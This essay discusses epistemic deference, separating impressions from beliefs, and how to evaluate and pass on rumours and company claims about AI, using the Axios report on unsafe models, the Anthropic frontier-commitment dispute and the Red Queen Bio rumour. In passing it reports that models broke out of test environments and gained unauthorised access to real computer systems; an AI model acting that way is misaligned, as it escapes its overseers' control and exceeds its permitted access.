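Lewis argues that people should defer far more than they do, and that on almost any question your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other person equally well placed to judge. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable and have told each other everything they know about the tree. An outsider who knew only their two estimates would have no reason to favour either, and would do best on average by taking the midpoint. Adam knows that he is no more likely to be right than Beatrice, so he should do the same. If he gives his own estimate a little extra weight because the shape of the leaves still convinces him, he counts the leaves twice, since he already used them to reach 80%.

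Splitting the difference makes most sense here because Adam and Beatrice have the same evidence, unlike five friends with separate sources.

Lewis also appeals to the wisdom of crowds. If many people's errors are independent and centred on the truth, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 100 people's estimates is about ten times as accurate as one person's. If those 100 people are only repeating ten forecasters, the gain is at best about threefold. On technical questions, Lewis recommends following the experts where they agree and having little confidence in any answer where they don't. There's no point in averaging the experts' shared view with your own when theirs is far more reliable.

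It can be hard to tell which experts to defer to. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s wondering whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. AI timelines pose a similar problem. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave surveys of AI researchers less weight than Clarke expected, and Clarke approved, because forecasting isn't those researchers' job. Someone else might trust the researchers over the forecasters. Anyone who wants to defer has to choose between such groups first, largely by their own judgement.

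A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* attributed much of the dispute to different views about which mistake is more common. Lewis seems to think that people in effective altruism mostly trust their own arguments too much, while Yudkowsky thinks the opposite and worries that efforts to correct overconfidence easily go too far.

Lewis concedes that a community in which everyone deferred would never discover anything, and so recommends keeping two numbers, much as MichaelA does. You can investigate an unpopular theory and argue for it in public while privately thinking it's probably wrong. But *Dangers of deference* recommends also giving your own impression substantial weight in decisions, without throwing away other people's arguments.

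In a reply to MichaelA, a commenter called xccf made a fuller case for choosing work by your own impression. If everyone did this, the community would spread its effort over many possibilities, roughly in proportion to how many people found each convincing, whereas people acting on a similar all-things-considered belief might crowd into the most popular one. People also understand their own reasons better than borrowed ones, so they are less likely to misapply them, and they may work harder on a plan that makes sense to them.

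MichaelA accepted the last two points but not the first. Suppose Alice thinks X matters most but has the skills for Y, while Bob thinks Y matters most but has the skills for X. If they trust each other's judgement, they may do best to swap. People also can't all form a well-informed view on every question that affects their career. MichaelA would rather have people keep track of how uncertain the shared belief is and spread the community's work accordingly. xccf replied that they would also need to know what everyone else was already doing.

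Barnett's paper shows when independence helps a group, using a team of five who vote on the answers to logic problems. Violet is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, and their errors are independent. If everyone votes for their own answer, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If everyone copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time. With these numbers, one player can copy Violet without changing the team's odds. Once a second player copies her, Violet controls three of the five votes, and the team does no better than she would alone.

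The result depends on how often each person is right and on which problems. If Violet were right 99% of the time and the others 60%, or if she only failed on problems that were also too hard for them, they should all copy her. The result also concerns choices that are combined with many others, such as a vote in a group or one researcher's choice of project in a large field. A patient deciding whether to take a medicine has no team to correct a mistake, so xccf's argument about spreading effort doesn't apply, and the patient should use the all-things-considered belief.

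### Whether people can keep the two apart

Robin Hanson, the economist who ran Overcoming Bias, liked the proposal to separate impressions from beliefs but doubted that the boundary between them was clear. The 2009 version limited impressions to evidence you had verified yourself. In a comment quoted on the EA Forum, Hanson asked what to do with something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia, or something someone else vaguely remembered looking up long ago. There is a range of such cases, each a little less direct than the last.

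Later definitions are more useful. *Six Roles for Inclination* uses "inclination" for a judgement that sets aside other people's opinions on the question itself but keeps everything else. So your own forecast can use an encyclopedia's figure for chip production, but not another forecaster's date. If Violet's disagreement prompts a teammate to recheck her own work and the teammate finds a mistake, her new answer is still her own, because she can justify it without mentioning Violet. If she finds no mistake and switches anyway, she is deferring. This definition settles most of Hanson's cases, though a listener can still count the same evidence twice when two people used the same encyclopedia.

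The other objection, raised by several commenters on these posts, is that the two beliefs mix over time. Lifland forgetting why he moved to 2035 may be an example. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's post, described how this can happen unnoticed. Someone you admire gives you a technical reason why AI is a certain number of years away. You think the reason persuaded you, when really you used it as an excuse to defer to the person. Clarke admitted to having done this a lot.

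You can check whether you are relying on trust in the source by asking whether the same reason would have persuaded you as much coming from a stranger. Writing down your own estimate before asking for anyone else's also helps. Emrik suggested, more drastically, that people whose main contribution is sharing their opinions should pay attention mostly to technical evidence and partly ignore what others think. This would make their beliefs a less reliable guide for their own decisions, but more useful to everyone who hears them.

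## Passing on rumours and company claims about AI

After you have traced a claim as far as you can and decided how much you trust it, you still have to decide whether to repeat it. You can stay silent, check further, or pass it on and state its source, how many independent sources you know of, and how confident you are.

It makes sense to keep a claim to yourself when it could do harm if false and your listener couldn't do anything useful with it if true. A claim is worth checking when that's quick, or when people will act on what you tell them. Nobody can verify more than a little of what they hear, so most claims worth repeating will need a label saying they're unverified.

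### Asserting a claim or reporting it

If you say "Maria told me that the company has cancelled the launch" instead of "the company has cancelled the launch", you vouch only that Maria said so, not that the launch was cancelled. Your statement is true even if Maria was wrong, and your listener knows to ask how she would know.

Suppose the listener puts the odds of a cancellation at 1 to 4, and Maria is four times as likely to report one if it has happened as if it hasn't. Her report should raise the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. If you repeat it without mentioning her, the listener may assume that you checked, and treat your report as 20 times as likely if the cancellation has happened as if it hasn't. They then reach odds of 20 to 4, or about 83%, even though their only evidence is Maria's report.

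You still have some responsibility for a rumour when you name Maria as your source. People can use "I heard that" to spread an accusation they wouldn't defend, and listeners may remember the accusation but forget who made it. So it helps to add your own judgement, such as "Maria told me, but she works in another department, and I think there's about a 50% chance it's true."

### The Axios report and its retellings

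*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. Madison Mills attributed this to more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Both companies replied.

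A short retelling can keep all of this:

Axios reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubt their companies' strongest models can be safely released. It cites over two dozen unnamed sources, and insiders disagree about whether the problem is fixable. OpenAI says new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

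A worse one would be "AI companies admit that their new models are too dangerous to release." It leaves out the unnamed sources and the replies, and it turns some employees' doubts into an admission by their employers.

Real retellings lost some of the same details. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) kept the number of sources but left out the companies' replies. It concluded that "industry leaders" were seriously concerned, although several of Mills's sources had complained that executives were out of touch with the risks. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) also kept the number, and quoted a post by Greg Casar, a member of Congress, who wrote that employees "say they're building models too powerful to be safe" without mentioning that the sources were unnamed.

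Someone who read all of these would still have seen only one report. Some of the people who described the debates to Mills worked outside the companies, and readers can't tell how many had first-hand knowledge, so "more than two dozen sources" doesn't mean two dozen employees who doubt that the models are safe.

Other evidence supports parts of the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had described a stronger model that it had no current plans to release. But Anthropic called it one of many exploratory models it never intended to release, so this doesn't show that Anthropic withheld it for safety reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had announced over the summer that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. That supports the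 claim that the models are hard to control. The claim about what many employees believe still rests mostly on people readers can't identify.

### What an interested source can get right

You can learn a lot from a source you don't trust if you know what it is unlikely to lie about. Scott Alexander's *Bounded Distrust* gives the example of a liberal who sees Fox News report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium with live footage. The liberal should believe it, because the network may slant the news but has never done anything like inventing a shooting, and would face a huge scandal if it did.

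Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Bounded Distrust* accepts the central idea but warns that it's hard to know what to trust from whom. By the rules in Mowshowitz's shorter practical guide, which LessWrong lists under epistemic hygiene, you can usually rely on the body of a news article not to state a plain physical falsehood. You can't rely on it to include what its subject would want you to know, or on the reporter to have checked that the people quoted are right. Headlines are even less reliable, partly because reporters usually don't write them. The headline on Mills's article called the models "too powerful to ever release", and TMZ's headline repeated the "ever", although some of the insiders in Mills's article thought the problem was fixable.

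Mowshowitz also recommends looking at what a writer was careful not to say. If a stronger statement would have helped the story, its absence suggests that the writer couldn't support it. This is easy to overdo. One reader tried the rules on a Reuters article about the 2023 attack on Brazil's government buildings. The article mentioned no frightened or injured staff, so the reader inferred that the buildings might have been empty, and another news report confirmed that Congress was in recess. But the reader thought the overall interpretation the rules produced would have sounded like a conspiracy theory if anyone else had suggested it.

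A company's statement about itself is better evidence of what the company says than of whether it is true. Careful and careless companies would both say that they take safety seriously, so that statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A specific claim that employees could contradict is stronger evidence. For example, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, which is more informative than the assurance that it "may slow down or hold back". An embarrassing admission, such as the summer's announcements about models breaking out of tests, is stronger still, because the company had little reason to invent it.

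A retelling should also be no more certain than the original wording. OpenAI said its new requirements "could" slow releases, so it would be inaccurate to report that they will.

### Did Anthropic commit not to advance the frontier?

Many people in AI safety once believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning it would not release models more capable than the best already available. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as such an advance. People who felt misled began looking for a record of the promise.

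Nobody in the discussions that followed produced a written promise by Anthropic to stay behind its competitors. Anthropic had written that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had also said that it held back the first version of Claude in 2022 to use it for safety research, and began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models was smaller. These statements show a preference and an early practice. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained firmer commitments, but they tied the development of stronger models to safety measures and didn't require Anthropic to stay behind its competitors.

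The best evidence for a promise comes from people who spoke with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly came away believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. His statement was later taken down, so most readers know it only from people who saw or quoted it. The writer Gwern gave a first-hand account of a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, from which Gwern understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only "second-best" ones until someone else caught up.

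These accounts are good evidence of what the two listeners understood, but weaker evidence of what Amodei said. The real percentages are unknown, but suppose a listener would get this impression 90% of the time from a real commitment and 45% of the time from a loosely worded intention. One account would then double the odds that he made a commitment rather than loosely stated an intention. A second account probably adds less, because wording that misled one listener could easily have misled the other.

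Second-hand reports add less evidence. The critic Mikhail Samin wrote that Nishad Singh, another early investor, had the same impression. Other people said Anthropic employees had told them the same thing, but didn't want to name those employees.

Some staff deny there was a commitment. One group told a critic that holding back might have been the company's de facto strategy for a while, but was never an explicit policy. Another employee, who had known the community since before Anthropic existed, had hardly heard of the supposed promise before Claude 3. Someone replied that a different employee had confidently called it widespread in 2022, and privately sent the first employee that person's exact words. The first employee read them and said the description was inaccurate. Everyone else had only the two conflicting accounts, because they couldn't see the message itself.

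The denials are first-hand evidence about what those employees heard. They don't rule out that Amodei told investors something firmer, and the employees have an interest in their company's reputation. Critics also find it strange that so many people misunderstood in the same way over several years, and that the misunderstanding helped Anthropic. The other side replies that people who badly wanted one responsible company may have mistaken a statement of current plans for a promise. Plans can also change, and one commenter guessed that Anthropic did intend to hold back until mid-2022 but changed course around the time ChatGPT came out.

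It's reasonable to say that several people came away from talks with Amodei expecting Anthropic to hold back, and that Anthropic's early statements gave them some reason to. The public evidence isn't enough to say that Anthropic broke a promise. Nor can we say there was never a promise without knowing what happened in private conversations. People still disagree about how firmly Amodei spoke, and whether Anthropic should have corrected the impression once it knew how many people had it.

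### The Red Queen Bio rumour

In November 2025, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that develops defences against AI-assisted biological weapons, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Red Queen Bio to Counter AI-Enabled Bioweapon Threats* (2025). Two days after the start-up announced its launch, Samin posted on X about hearing that it was automating equipment that could make viruses, and asked whether people trusted OpenAI with access to that equipment. Samin called this a rumour but also called such equipment "insane", and the post got about 497,000 views.

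Samin had one source and had checked the wording with that person three times. Samin later wrote that the post was meant to get answers or, failing that, to draw attention and perhaps make the government step in. Samin would probably have deleted the post if the company had privately explained its security plans.

Hannu Rajaniemi, a co-founder, called the post inaccurate. He denied that the company worked on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. He wrote that the company used AI to design countermeasures in safe model systems, and that he too was very concerned about AI directly controlling automated labs in the future. He did not answer Samin's questions, which included whether the company had equipment that could make viruses and whether OpenAI's models would have access to it.

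It helps to check each part of the rumour separately. OpenAI's investment was public, and OpenAI later described working with Red Queen Bio to test how its models plan and improve laboratory experiments. People close to the start-up confirmed that the equipment could make viruses, but said this was normal for a biology lab. It remained unclear whether AI systems would control the equipment, which was the part of the rumour that would have justified the most alarm.

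Besides the thin sourcing, critics objected to how the claim was presented. Samin's LessWrong repost didn't explain that the company's purpose was defence against biological threats. Samin had copied the text from the original post, which was attached to the company's announcement, and added the context after a complaint. Richard Ngo criticised Samin for putting alarming phrases next to OpenAI's name without explaining how the harm would happen or what the company should do instead. Ngo disclosed that he was friends with the founders and held about two-thirds of his net worth in OpenAI shares, which lets readers weigh his criticism too.

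Samin treated the unanswered questions as a bad sign. Other commenters thought a company under public attack might reasonably say little whether or not it had anything to hide. If so, its silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Rajaniemi's partial answers are slightly more informative, because he chose to reply and still avoided the main questions.

Labelling the rumour was right, but the label would have been better if it had mentioned the single source and separated what was public from what Samin had heard. The same question could have been asked without first calling the answer insane: "One person has told me that this company is automating equipment that could make viruses. Will AI systems control it?"

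### Whether a reminder helps

Psychologists have tested the much simpler habit of thinking about accuracy before sharing. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 of their group's experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. Some participants were randomly chosen to get a prompt, such as a question about whether an unrelated headline was accurate. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share true and false headlines.

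On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompts lowered the average intention to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309, a relative drop of about 10%. The average intention to share true ones hardly changed, going from 0.396 to 0.404. The gap between true and false grew by about 72%, a large increase mainly because the gap was small to begin with.

In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, an independent team, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), repeated one of the experiments using COVID-19 headlines. They found no effect in their first 701 participants. After they recruited 882 more, as their plan required, the combined data showed an effect about half the size of the original. In one of their analyses, the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it didn't, which would raise a 50% belief that it works to 63%.

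Later work makes it more likely that accuracy prompts have some effect. Researchers on both sides of the debate worked together on *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel, Rathje and colleagues), which covered 21 studies. Prompts improved the quality of what people intended to share in all 70 versions of the analysis. In the experiment reported in *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, prompts cut the sharing of misinformation by 4.9%. However, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a 16-country study in which prompts did not help in countries where belief in misinformation was higher.

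Effects on real platforms are smaller still. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) showed reminders to a random subset of 33 million Facebook users. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminders reduced the chance of sharing it in the next hour by 2.6%. On Twitter, three reminders a day for more than a week reduced misinformation sharing by 3.7% to 6.3%.

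A reminder takes almost no effort, so even these effects may be worth having. But the experiments measured whether people share a headline, and a person can share a true report about AI companies while leaving out its sources.

### When insiders can't speak openly

The most serious objection to this care is that it protects powerful organisations, because people who repeat only what they can prove will mostly repeat what companies choose to publish. A company controls its documents and can issue statements whenever it likes, while its employees may lose their jobs or break a contract if they speak. Samin has written that Anthropic's severance agreements once included concealed terms against criticising the company, and that the company dropped the practice only after OpenAI was publicly criticised for something similar.

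That is a good argument against requiring proof, but labelling a claim requires much less. Mills's sources reached a large audience without giving their names, and members of Congress called for action the same day. Casar's post left out the detail about sourcing but sensibly asked for the public to hear directly from the employees. A reporter who knows who the unnamed sources are can also judge whether they were in a position to know, and compare their accounts.

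Some insiders speak openly. Fortune reported that in September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, publicly accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with lives. An earlier Fortune (2026) article quoted another critic, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Readers can ask named people how they know, and hold them to their answers. But those willing to speak may not be typical, so readers can't tell from their statements how many of their colleagues agree.

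The reply has limits, because people drop the labels as they repeat a claim, and a detailed account of how a source knows something might identify them. Labelling a rumour may also fail to get a useful answer, as Samin found. Someone protecting a source can still say how many people they spoke to and whether those people saw the events themselves. They can also show more to a journalist or regulator who will keep it confidential. If even that is too risky, listeners should give the claim less weight, though a low probability of serious harm can still justify an investigation.

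### Whether critics face a higher standard

Some people think these norms are biased even when nobody has to stay anonymous. On LessWrong, a user proposed that anyone whose writing will make people think worse of a real person or organisation should follow journalistic standards, such as citing sources. Another called this a selective demand for rigour, arguing that if criticism needs citations and praise doesn't, a community will end up thinking too well of everyone, including AI companies. The first user answered that high standards improve criticism without softening it, and that they would have accepted an attack on Greenpeace twice as harsh if the author had substantiated it.

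Anthropic's defenders make the opposite complaint. During the frontier dispute, one objected that critics demanded great precision from the company but had themselves taken a single line from a blog post and even written a song about it. A critic replied that a company building something that might cause human extinction owes the public more explanation than its critics do. The defender answered that critics' mistakes matter too, because obstructing Anthropic could be dangerous if its work reduces the risk.

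A company has more power and information than its critics, so it should have to answer more questions, but people still shouldn't present guesses about it as fact. A false accusation can cause harm that false praise doesn't, which is a reason to check accusations first. However, false reassurance can do just as much harm when people use it to decide where to work or invest.

The frontier dispute began as praise. For years, people repeated that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and some trusted it more because of it. They collected most of the evidence only after Claude 3 came out and the claim had turned into an accusation. If they had asked for a written source when the claim was still praise, they might have found out much earlier that there wasn't one.
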